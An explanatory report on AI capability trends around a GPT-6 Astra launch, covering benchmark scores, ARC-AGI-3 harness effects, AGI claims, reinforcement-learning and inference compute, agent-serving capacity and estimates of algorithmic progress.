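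A lot changed besides compute. OpenAI credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", and says it trained Astra specifically for professional environments. For the first time, it also gave other models a significant role in supervising the training. Brockman declined to discuss the architecture, but Latent Space, a newsletter whose writers had early access, calls the model "lightly looped". In a looped network, the data passes through some of the same layers more than once, so the model does more arithmetic with each parameter. If that description is right, the formula C = 6ND would need adjusting for Astra. Brockman also said that much of the compute went into safety and alignment, so the total would overstate how much compute OpenAI used to make Astra more capable.

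### How much better Astra was

The gains over GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, ranged from enormous to almost nothing. These scores come from OpenAI's launch post:

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench Science | Scientific work through a command line | 22.4% | 64.6% |
| AutomationBench | Business tasks across several applications | 18.1% | 41.4% |
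| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level maths | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer through its screen | 65.7% | 72.6% |
| DeepSWE | Software engineering | 72.7% | 74.1% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 94.6% | 96.0% |
| LifeSciBench | Life sciences | 59.9% | 60.3% |

Percentage points are a poor way to compare these gains. Astra failed about a seventh as many FrontierMath problems as Sol, but its shortfall from a perfect score on OSWorld was only a fifth smaller. It was faster on OSWorld, though, taking around 40 minutes per task in OpenAI's simulations, compared with around 75 for Sol. Benchmark scores also don't reflect Astra's contribution to a proof that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie no more than 186 apart, which improved on the previous best bound of 240.

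Comparisons with rival models need more caution because OpenAI kept editing them. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, *Fortune*'s Emily Forlini compared archived copies of the launch post and found five changed figures. The FrontierMath score for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. OpenAI told *Fortune* that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points between runs.

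Astra's gains look more modest on the ECI than in the most impressive rows of the table. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports an ECI score of 166 for Astra, against 164 for Fable 5.1 and 162 for Sol. The four-point gain over Sol is about three and a half months of progress at the frontier's recent pace. Astra set a record of 170 on maths benchmarks alone, but scored 164 on software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167.

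On launch day, Astra scored 61.2 on a widely used index from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. That was almost no gain over Sol's 60.9 and well below Fable 5.1's 65.7. Willison (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra*, described this as an exception to otherwise strong results.

The tie between Astra and Sol lasted one day. On 4 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced some of its tests with harder ones and doubled the weight of tests with private questions or answers, which labs can't easily train for. This put Astra four points ahead of Sol. A few days later, after two more tests were replaced, the unchanged Astra model scored 53, level with Fable 5.1, and Sol scored 47.

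The tests that Artificial Analysis dropped include GPQA Diamond, on which both OpenAI models already scored close to 100%, and a test of customer support for a bank, on which Astra had done worse than Sol. A new version of Terminal-Bench, with a weight of 10%, accounts for 1.9 of the six points because Astra leads Sol on it by 59.1% to 39.9%. The firm said it had been planning these changes for months, and the rebuilt index is probably the better measure because it is harder to game. But the size of the lead doesn't mean much if the choice of tests can turn a tie into a six-point lead within a week. Astra's score has since changed again, to 57, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*.

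Part of Astra's improvement is that it writes less to reach a given score, which the scores themselves don't show. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 27,000 output tokens per task for Astra and 78,000 for Fable 5.1 at the same overall score. On coding tasks, Astra used a third as many tokens as Sol. But OpenAI charges two and a half times as much per token for Astra as for Sol, so a task on the main index still costs about 60% more with Astra. Astra also did worse than Sol on GDPval-AA, a set of paid work tasks from 44 occupations, possibly because it stopped too early. It took about half as many turns per task as Sol did.

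### The two ARC-AGI-3 scores

A score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 did more than any other result to start talk of AGI. The test consists of turn-based games without instructions, so players have to work out both the rules and the goal. Players score higher when they use fewer actions, so the test measures how quickly they learn. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, tried the games on about 500 members of the public and found that people could solve all of them.

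ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two sets of scores because the foundation ran Astra in two harnesses. A harness is the software that passes information to a model and carries out its actions. The standard harness is the same for every company's model and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own memory features, which keep the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condense a long history instead of discarding it.

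| Model and reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | Not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra, none | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra did better with good memory and no extended reasoning than with poor memory and as much reasoning as it could use. OpenAI had found the same weakness in July, when it investigated Sol's low scores. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also deleted the oldest moves once the record grew too long. Fixing both problems raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output to about a sixth, without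 further training.

The popular comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% therefore mixes two harnesses. In the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still an eightfold improvement. With memory turned on, Sol's 38.3% is also far below all of Astra's scores, though Sol's figure comes from the public games and Astra's from a restricted set. So most of the difference between the two models is real. It is less clear how much of it came from the larger training run, and a near-perfect score doesn't seem to require that run. The Next Web reports that Nvidia built a harness in which Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2%, cleared every level.

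The standard harness is fairer for comparing models from different companies, but the adapter is arguably fairer for comparing Astra with people, who remember what they were thinking a move ago. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage in learning efficiency for longer.

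### The claim that AGI had arrived

Brockman told reporters at the launch that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, and closed the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". He left it to users to decide whether Astra qualified. In the Stratechery interview he called AGI a "blurry thing", and said that most people's threshold would fall somewhere around the previous model, Astra itself, or the next model. OpenAI's launch posts did not use the term.

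Huang was more direct, writing on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived" and that 400,000 more GPUs were about to come online. He was replying to Chase Lochmiller, whose company Crusoe built OpenAI's Texas site and who had called the site the birthplace of AGI. Huang, Lochmiller and Brockman all stood to gain from being believed, though that doesn't make them wrong. According to The Next Web, Nvidia had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February and Crusoe was raising about $3 billion. Brockman's company, OpenAI, sells Astra and was rumoured to be preparing to go public, according to PC Gamer. On the same day as Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay in which he called for extreme caution and predicted that labs would slow down voluntarily.

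ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI, although Astra had just beaten its test. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The test consists of games with fixed rules and clear endings, which most of life lacks, and ARC Prize said at launch that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. The foundation has an interest in saying so, since it builds the next benchmark whenever a model beats the current one. But it stated this limit before it knew the result, so its refusal is more credible than a new objection would be.

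Two months later the same argument started again over Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The academic Ethan Mollick called it "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI" (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*). "Jagged" here means brilliant at some tasks and oddly poor at others.

### Tests on real work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, so the most relevant evidence comes from giving models real jobs. In February 2026, Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho tried to hand over some of his tasks to AI, and it failed all of them. His colleagues then assembled a larger set of tasks from their regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and marked the results by the standards they apply to staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models in October, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, met 65% of the marking criteria on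 average.

Going from complete failure to 65% in eight months is fast, even allowing for the different tasks. But a manager who receives a report with a third of the requirements missing will normally send it back. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the successors of both October leaders. Those two successors had the highest ECI scores at the time, but none of the six models met the standard for an employee.

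Hong and colleagues give several reasons why a model can do so well on benchmarks and still fall short at work. Benchmark designers prefer tasks that are easy to grade, and they usually set the difficulty to separate new models from old ones rather than to match what a person can do. Labs also sometimes train for the tests. Real tasks often begin with finding out what the job is, which a benchmark question normally states. Epoch AI is a single research organisation, and its work may be harder or easier to automate than average. But it's hard to see how a model could meet the charter's definition without matching the staff of an ordinary research office.

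SemiAnalysis found similar unevenness in a test of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering. The original Astra had also trailed in that field on the ECI.

### Whether AI still needs giant supercomputers

Four months before Astra's launch, Lockwood argued that the era of giant training clusters was ending. Microsoft had spent billions on a machine to train GPT-4.5, and engineers had to watch its new, unreliable hardware around the clock, yet the model wasn't good enough to justify its price. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, delighted people even though it apparently came from a smaller, older cluster. Lockwood concluded that better models would come from smarter designs, and that companies were finishing their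 enormous data centres mostly because they had already started them.

Lockwood helped support such a run at Microsoft, so the account of how painful it was deserves weight. The claim about o1's cluster is an inference from release dates and what the companies didn't announce. Lockwood now works for VAST, which sells data storage to AI companies, and had usage data from a couple of dozen production training runs. Most of those runs trained moderately sized models for hours or days. But a frontier lab does only one or two giant runs a year, so a sample that small could easily include no giant runs.

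Astra contradicts the forecast fairly directly. GPT-4.5 was supposed to have put OpenAI off very large training runs, but OpenAI went on to do its largest run ever, and the resulting model led the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Jensen Huang's promise of 400,000 more GPUs suggests that the next generation of clusters is coming, although his company, Nvidia, profits from selling them.

The cost of serving large models has also changed. Lockwood estimated from GPT-4.5's price that it needed about 120 GPUs to answer a prompt, spread over 15 servers with slow links between them. If those were H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each, they had 9.6 terabytes between them. A single GB200 rack has 13.4 terabytes, with fast connections throughout. GPT-4.5 may have been a reasonable model released one hardware generation too early. OpenAI charged 15 times as much for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4o, but charges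 only two and a half times as much for Astra as for Sol.

One part of Lockwood's argument still holds. A big cluster can be used to train an ordinary model quickly or a huge one slowly. A run that takes 10,000 GPUs a month takes 100,000 GPUs about three days, and a shorter run is easier to staff and wastes less time if it fails. Training Astra on 100,000 GPUs therefore doesn't prove that it is exceptionally large, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed its size. Astra's success also doesn't show that OpenAI needed a cluster that large to build something nearly as good.

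### Why none of these runs isolates compute

To isolate the effect of compute, a lab would have to train the same design on the same data mixture at two compute budgets, apply the same reinforcement learning to both models and test them in the same harness. Labs do this with small models when they fit scaling laws. They don't do it at full size, because a control run for Astra with last year's methods might cost a billion dollars and would produce a model nobody would use.

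Outsiders can't correct for the other changes because they don't know what those were. The number of GPUs used for Astra is public, but the length of the run, the amount of data, the number of parameters and the share of reinforcement learning are not. For Sol, not even the number of GPUs is public, so nobody outside OpenAI can say how many times more compute Astra used.

The models that labs release are also a biased sample. A lab that gets a mediocre model from an expensive run can keep it private or give it a less ambitious name. GPT-4.5 is unusual because OpenAI released it even though it was disappointing. If other large runs failed and labs didn't disclose it, the public record makes large runs look more reliable than they are.

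Astra leads Sol by four points on the ECI, but the launches give little evidence of whether more compute or better methods produced the lead. Based on the slope within the Llama families, about 2.5 times the compute would produce a gain of that size if the methods stayed the same. If methods improve threefold a year, ten months of improvement would produce it with no extra compute.

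## Compute spent on reinforcement learning and on running models

Until OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, nearly all training compute went into pretraining. Developers now also use a lot of compute for reinforcement learning (RL) and for inference, which means running the finished model, including the long reasoning it writes before an answer. A FLOP doesn't add the same amount of ability in each of these uses, so a model's total compute is a less reliable guide to its ability than it used to be.

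### How reinforcement learning uses compute

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe the process in unusual detail. They mostly trained a model with 8 billion parameters on maths problems with known answers, repeating four steps thousands of times:

1. Some of the chips, the generators, run the current model on 48 problems and write 16 attempts at each, or 768 in all. An attempt can have up to 12,288 tokens of reasoning and 2,048 tokens of solution.
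2. A checker compares each final answer with the known one and gives the attempt a score.
3. The algorithm subtracts the average score for that problem. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right and score 1, while the rest score 0, each right attempt gets +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25.
4. The remaining chips, the trainers, adjust the parameters to make the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely. They then send the new parameters to the generators.

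If all 16 attempts are right, or all are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from them. A lab therefore needs problems that the model solves only some of the time, and harder ones as the model improves. RL also gets little information from each attempt. Pretraining can correct the model at every token, but RL gives a single score to an attempt of up to 14,336 tokens.

In reinforcement learning, generating the attempts takes most of the time, although it accounts for only about a quarter of the computation. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter, and training on it takes 6. Generation is slower because a model has to produce each token before it can start the next, whereas in pretraining the whole text already exists and the chips can process thousands of tokens together.

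Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives figures that show how memory bandwidth can limit the speed of running a model. Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model, has a trillion parameters, which take up 500 gigabytes in a 4-bit format. A rack of 72 GB200 chips can read 576 terabytes per second from memory, so reading all the parameters takes 0.87 milliseconds. The model is a mixture of experts, and if about 32 billion of its parameters are active for each token, the rack could do the arithmetic for nearly 10,000 tokens in that time. Generating 500 replies at once requires only 500 tokens per step, so the rack's arithmetic units are idle most of the time while the parameters are read.

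Labs can reduce the waste by running more attempts at once and by not leaving some chips idle while others finish. Khatri and colleagues kept some chips generating text while others trained the model, and loaded the new parameters partway through an attempt. The model reached about the same final performance with noticeably less compute.

### Ord's estimate of the returns

OpenAI announced o1 with two charts of its accuracy on AIME, a competition maths exam, one plotted against RL compute and the other against the compute spent on each answer. Both horizontal axes were logarithmic and covered roughly a hundredfold increase, but OpenAI had removed the numbers from them.

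Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, compared the two slopes in October 2025. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), which replies to Ord, a hundred times the inference compute took accuracy from around 20% to around 80%. A hundred times the RL compute took it only from around 33% to around 66%. That is 30 points for each tenfold increase in inference compute and about 16 for each tenfold increase in RL compute. RL therefore needs about twice as many tenfold increases to produce the same gain:

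gain from x times the RL compute ≈ gain from √x times the inference compute

Increasing RL compute 10 times improves performance about as much as increasing inference compute 3.2 times, and increasing it 10,000 times improves performance about as much as increasing inference compute 100 times. Ord found the same slope in the training curve for o3, OpenAI's next reasoning model, whose accuracy rose from about 26% to 88% as RL compute increased 10,000 times.

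Labs still made rapid progress with RL because they started with so little RL compute. DeepSeek's early reasoning model R1-Zero used 100,000 GPU-hours of RL, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute, according to Khatri and colleagues. Ten times as much RL would have raised the model's total training compute by only a third. The next tenfold increase would have multiplied the total by 3.5, and the one after that by 8. Ord expected the period when labs could scale up RL with little effect on total compute to end soon after GPT-5. He estimated that a gain as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take about a million times as much RL compute.

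Ord also argued that RL mostly helps by teaching a model to make good use of longer reasoning. If so, a developer pays for that reasoning every time someone uses the model, on top of the one-time cost of training.

Epoch AI agrees that harder tasks often need more steps, and that extra inference is often the better use of compute for tasks a model can already do. But it considers the 10,000-fold figure weak, because Ord estimated the slopes from a few points on unlabelled axes. It also points out that OpenAI had little reason to use RL compute efficiently while RL was a tiny part of the budget. With better methods and more varied tasks, the curve could be steeper.

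### What the RL scaling studies found

Khatri and colleagues give some support to that last point. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on GB200 chips, compared several published RL recipes, and fitted each with an S-shaped curve:

R − R₀ = (A − R₀) × 1 / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here R is the share of correct attempts on problems held out of training, R₀ is that share at the start, and C is the RL compute. A is the ceiling that the recipe approaches with unlimited compute, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

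With B set to 1 for illustration, a run at ten times C_mid achieves 91% of the possible gain, and a run at a hundred times C_mid achieves 99%, so the second tenfold increase adds only about 8 percentage points. Extra compute can't take a model past the ceiling unless the developer also changes the recipe, the tasks or the model.

The ceilings differed a lot between recipes. The generators and trainers used different software, which gave slightly different probabilities for the same token. Doing the last layer's arithmetic in 32 bits removed much of the mismatch and raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Some recipes that looked better in short runs ended up worse in long ones. According to Epoch AI, the team's recipe, ScaleRL, rose more than twice as steeply as GRPO, the method DeepSeek had used. That gap is about as large as the one Ord found between RL and inference, so his exchange rate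 could well be specific to OpenAI's 2024 methods.

For a good recipe, the curve also predicted later performance well. A fit to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of ScaleRL's largest run closely matched its performance at 100,000 GPU-hours. Model size mattered too. A later version of the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) notes that a larger mixture-of-experts model matched and then passed the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL compute. More pretraining can thus make RL more productive, which makes their contributions hard to separate.

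These runs are tiny compared with what the 600-exaFLOP/s cluster could do. With 120,000 GB200s, it would complete the 100,000-hour run in 50 minutes, if the work could be spread over that many chips. Fifty days of RL on the whole cluster would use 1,440 times as much compute as that run. The published test covered a doubling of compute, so a forecast that far beyond it deserves little trust.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a second reason for caution. It found theoretical support for performance following either an S-shaped curve or a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of compute. The two look alike over a short range, but only the S-curve levels off. How well either predicted later performance depended on the training data and the subject of the test. Training on maths reliably improved maths performance, but on many other tasks it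 made one of two open models, Qwen and Gemma, better and the other worse. The ceiling Khatri's team measured was for maths, and nobody has published an equivalent curve for tasks such as running a project.

### Whether the slowdown came

Progress sped up around the time labs adopted reasoning and RL. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in the best capability scores to April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons to October 2024. April was five months before o1, so RL can't easily explain all of the speedup. The slowdown Ord expected hasn't appeared in 2026, but this is weak evidence about his exchange rate because labs also returned to larger pretraining runs that year and kept improving their methods.

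Newer evidence goes against his view that the cost of long answers will last. OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 used only 5 million that December. Because GPT-5.2 cost more per token, Epoch AI estimates that the total cost fell by less, about threefold in eight months. In February, Epoch guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of capability was falling five- to tenfold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, later measured a 13-fold annual fall on benchmarks in maths, science and games.

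Benchmark scores probably overstate the abilities of cheap models, since small models trained to imitate large ones tend to be brittle. Falling prices for last year's abilities also do little to help someone who needs this year's. The hardest tasks a model can do will usually be expensive when it first becomes able to do them, so Ord's point still holds at the frontier.

### Trading training against longer answers and more attempts

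Ord's exchange rate can tell a lab which to buy. Suppose a lab has spent R on RL for a model and expects to spend I on running it for users. Ten times the RL costs an extra 9R. Getting the same improvement from longer answers means multiplying inference by 3.2, which costs an extra 2.2I. The RL is cheaper if

2.2I > 9R, or I > 4.2R

If R is $100 million (an invented figure), a lab should buy the extra RL if it expects to spend more than about $420 million on running the model. A popular chatbot could easily exceed that. A model built for a single research problem wouldn't, so the lab should spend more on inference instead. If better recipes have doubled the slope of RL since o1, ten times the RL gives the same gain as ten times the inference, and the threshold drops to I = R, or $100 million in this example.

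Running many attempts in parallel is another way to spend inference compute. If a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.01)^N

which is 63% for 100 attempts and over 99.99% for 1,000. But somebody has to find the right answer among the wrong ones. A computer can do that for a program with tests or a formal proof. For a business plan it mostly can't, and a thousand drafts may be no more useful than three. Attempts also tend to share the same blind spots, so a problem with a success rate of zero stays unsolved however many copies try it.

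RL can reduce the benefit of running many attempts in parallel. Cheng and colleagues gave models 1,024 attempts at each problem, before and after RL. In most cases, especially in maths, RL raised the success rate of a single attempt but lowered the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024. The trained model used fewer strategies, an average of 2.66 per question in a sample of 240 questions, down from 3.24. On BoxNet, a reasoning task that the original model rarely solved, RL improved both measures, from 3.8% to 9.9% for a single attempt and from 34% to 51% for 1,024. About an eighth of the trained model's responses also used a strategy that hadn't appeared in the original model's 16 attempts at that question, although more attempts might have produced some of them. A lab that plans to run thousands of copies might therefore want a different kind of RL from one that sells single answers.

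### How many copies the cluster could run

Once training ends, a lab can use the same chips to run many copies of the model at once, and some of those copies could do AI research. By arithmetic alone, the number is enormous. For a model of Kimi K2.6's size, with an assumed 32 billion active parameters, each token takes 2 × 3.2 × 10^10 = 6.4 × 10^10 FLOP, so the cluster could process

6 × 10^20 / (6.4 × 10^10) ≈ 9.4 billion tokens per second

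If each copy writes 35 tokens per second, the speed Epoch AI assumes users will accept, that is enough for 270 million copies.

Real systems fall far short of this. Epoch AI modeled how long the chips spend on arithmetic and on moving data, and calibrated the model with 111 measured runs. For requests with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, Epoch AI estimates that a GB200 rack produces about 400,000 output tokens per second. The cluster's 1,667 racks would therefore produce about 670 million tokens per second, enough for 19 million copies. Much of the drop comes from processing input, because each copy processes eight input tokens for every token it writes.

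AI agents, which work through a task over many steps, need much longer inputs. In the agent sessions that Nvidia (2026) describes, the median context (all the text the model takes into account) grew from about 30,000 tokens at the first response to about 200,000 by the 300th. A model stores intermediate results for every token of context to avoid recomputing them, and it has to read them all again for each new token. By Epoch AI's figures, the stored results for one Kimi conversation of 128,000 tokens take up about 4 gigabytes, so even a full rack can hold only about 3,000 such conversations. With inputs that long, Epoch AI's estimate of worldwide output falls 40-fold. The cluster would then produce about 17 million tokens per second, enough for 500,000 copies of the model.

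Agents can do somewhat better than that if the system keeps the store between turns, since most of the text hasn't changed. But SemiAnalysis notes that long conversations then fill the chips' fast memory, so the system has to move some of the data to slower memory or disks and fetch it back in time.

Nvidia has published measurements of agents running on Kimi K3, a newer model, at an average of at least 50 tokens per second each. A system with 48 GB300 chips ran 48 agents, and one with 32 Rubin chips ran 1,024, though the latter result is provisional. The last two rows below scale these results up to a 600-exaFLOP/s cluster of each chip.

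| Basis | Chips | Output tokens per second | Copies at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic only, Kimi K2.6 | Any | 9.4 billion | 270 million |
| Epoch AI's estimate, 8,000-token inputs | 120,000 GB200 | 670 million | 19 million |
| Epoch AI's estimate, 128,000-token inputs | 120,000 GB200 | 17 million | 500,000 |
| Measured agents, Kimi K3 | 120,000 GB300 | 5.5 million | 120,000 |
| Measured agents, Kimi K3 | 34,000 Rubin | 44 million | 1.1 million |

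The number of copies also depends on speed, because a system can run far fewer of them when each has to be fast. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) compares two results for the same type of Rubin system. With 1,536 simultaneous requests, it generated 48,929 tokens per second in total but only 32 per request. With five requests, it generated 804 in total and 161 per request.

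These estimates are all for models much smaller than the cluster could train. The 100-day run could produce a mixture-of-experts model with 2.2 trillion active parameters, about 70 times as many as assumed for Kimi K2.6. Dividing Epoch AI's estimates by 70 gives about 280,000 copies with short inputs and 7,000 with long ones. The second number is probably too low, because the memory each conversation needs grows more slowly than the number of parameters. Still, a lab that trained the largest model it could would be able to run thousands of long-running agents on this cluster rather than millions.

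### Why FLOP/s misleads here

The GB300 and Rubin clusters in the table are both rated at 600 exaFLOP/s in dense FP8, but the Rubin cluster runs nine times as many agents. Nvidia chose how fast each agent generates text in this comparison, and the gap might be smaller at a lower speed. At any speed, though, FLOP/s isn't a good guide to how many agents a cluster can run, because the difference comes largely from things it doesn't measure, such as how quickly chips can read their memory.

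Epoch AI introduced its Inference Performance Index on 9 November 2026 for this reason. The index, described in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026), takes memory and the communication between chips into account. It expresses the results in GB300-equivalents, in the way that H100-equivalents compare chips by arithmetic speed. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li combined the index with chip sales and found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. Its 8-bit computing power grew only 2.6-fold, so tracking exaflops alone would have missed more than half of the growth in capacity.

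Artificial Analysis counts how many agents a system can run per megawatt, using recordings of real coding sessions. Forkast reports that a GB300 rack ran about 20 times as many agents per megawatt as Nvidia's older H200, with each agent writing 20 tokens per second. The H200 is an H100 with more memory. The two generations differ by only about a factor of two in FP8 arithmetic per megawatt.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

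The most striking use of many copies so far is OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem is whether a flow that starts smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) proves that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 agents worked together and found the answer 88 hours after the first ones started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write and check the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step.

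The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens in 88 hours, an average of 410,000 tokens per second, or 41 per agent. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it tried would cost $15 million at Astra's public prices. At those prices, the Navier–Stokes share comes to $6.5 million.

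OpenAI's researchers guided the agents. They gave groups different versions of the problem, asking some for a proof and others for a disproof. About 100 agents solved a related problem, the unforced Euler equations, in about 50 hours. The researchers then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them that solution. They later used OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them to the others. Partway through, they also switched the agents to a version of the model that had been trained further.

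The agents also built on human mathematics. Scientific American reports that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa first developed the approach the agents used. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on the same problems with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge, and alleged that OpenAI adopted the pair's method after hearing of their progress. OpenAI acknowledges that a rumour about the pair prompted its effort, but says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw their work. It can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models.

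The quality of the model may have mattered as much as the number of agents, so this result doesn't prove that enough copies can solve anything. The model was new, and OpenAI described it as "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra". The Euler result, which was also a major one, took a hundredth as many agents. Mathematics also suits this method unusually well because Lean can check whether a proof is correct, so the researchers could tolerate a huge number of failed attempts.

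The 600-exaFLOP/s cluster could probably run a team like this. With a model of Kimi K2.6's size working with long inputs, producing 410,000 tokens per second would use about 2% of the cluster's capacity. With the 2.2-trillion-parameter mixture, the low estimate of the cluster's output is 250,000 tokens per second, so writing the same 130 billion tokens could occupy the whole cluster for six days. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the size of its model. But even with 2.2 trillion active parameters, writing those tokens takes only 5.7 × 10^23 FLOP, about one three-thousandth of the arithmetic in the 100-day training run.

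## How much of the gain comes from compute and how much from better methods

A lab can improve its models by training with more compute or by using its compute more efficiently. Researchers agree that both have mattered a great deal, but their estimates of the yearly gain from better methods range from 1.6-fold to 60-fold.

### Effective compute

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better methods. If a new method reaches the same result with a third of the compute, a 100-day run that uses it matches a 300-day run with the old method. If training compute grows fivefold and methods improve threefold each year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year (5 × 3).

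It's hard to divide the credit for a product, but logarithms turn it into a sum. In base 10:

log 5 + log 3 = 0.70 + 0.48 = 1.18

Compute accounts for 0.70 of the 1.18 orders of magnitude of yearly growth in effective compute, or 59%, and better methods account for the other 41%. The split uses logarithms because each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly the same number of ECI points. At the rate found in the Llama families, a 15-fold increase in effective compute should add 11 to 13 points. The frontier has recently gained a similar 14 points a year, so the growth rates for compute and methods are at least plausible together.

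The split depends on how fast labs buy chips as well as on how good their researchers are. If every lab stopped buying chips, all later progress would come from better methods, even if methods improved no faster than before. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) assumes that hardware improves 1.5-fold a year for the same money and that investment grows 2.5-fold a year. After adding better algorithms, it conservatively estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold a year.

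On the 600-exaFLOP/s cluster, next year's methods could match today's 100-day run in 33 days if the yearly gain is threefold, or in 10 days if it is tenfold.

### Estimates from released models

The threefold figure comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 that researchers had tested on the same few collections of text. They then fitted a version of the Chinchilla loss formula in which each parameter and each token counts for more as the years pass:

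N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀))

Better methods halved the compute needed to reach a given loss about every eight months, with a 95% range of 5 to 14 months. Between 2014 and 2023, this adds up to a 22,000-fold gain, while compute itself grew roughly a million-fold. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for 58% of the combined gain. A different calculation, which averages each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added, puts compute's share at 60–95%.

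Nobody has observed a 22,000-fold gain directly, because nobody in 2014 trained a model with enough compute for the comparison. Compute and methods also improved together, so their effects are hard to separate statistically. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that progress might be up to nine times slower than the study found. Anson Ho, one of the study's lead authors, concedes in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that this is "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

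Other researchers pick a level of ability, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and fit a line to them to estimate how fast methods are improving. With few models, the estimate can be absurd. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. If that happened every month, the compute needed to reach a given level of ability would fall by a factor of 244 million (5^12) a year.

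*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, averages such lines over many levels of ability to measure how quickly later models match earlier ones with less compute. A reader on LessWrong objected that the result depends heavily on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Their developers are thought to have used a lot of compute to make up for weak methods, so almost any later model looks like a breakthrough by comparison. The measurement is useful for predicting how soon others will catch up with an inefficient model, but it is weak evidence of how fast the best methods are improving.

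Ho and colleagues, who developed the method behind the ECI in 2025, also found faster progress than earlier studies had. Epoch AI gives their main estimate as sixfold a year. In February 2026 Ho's best guess was tenfold, including reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. Compute would account for 70% of the gain at the low end of that range and 29% at the high end.

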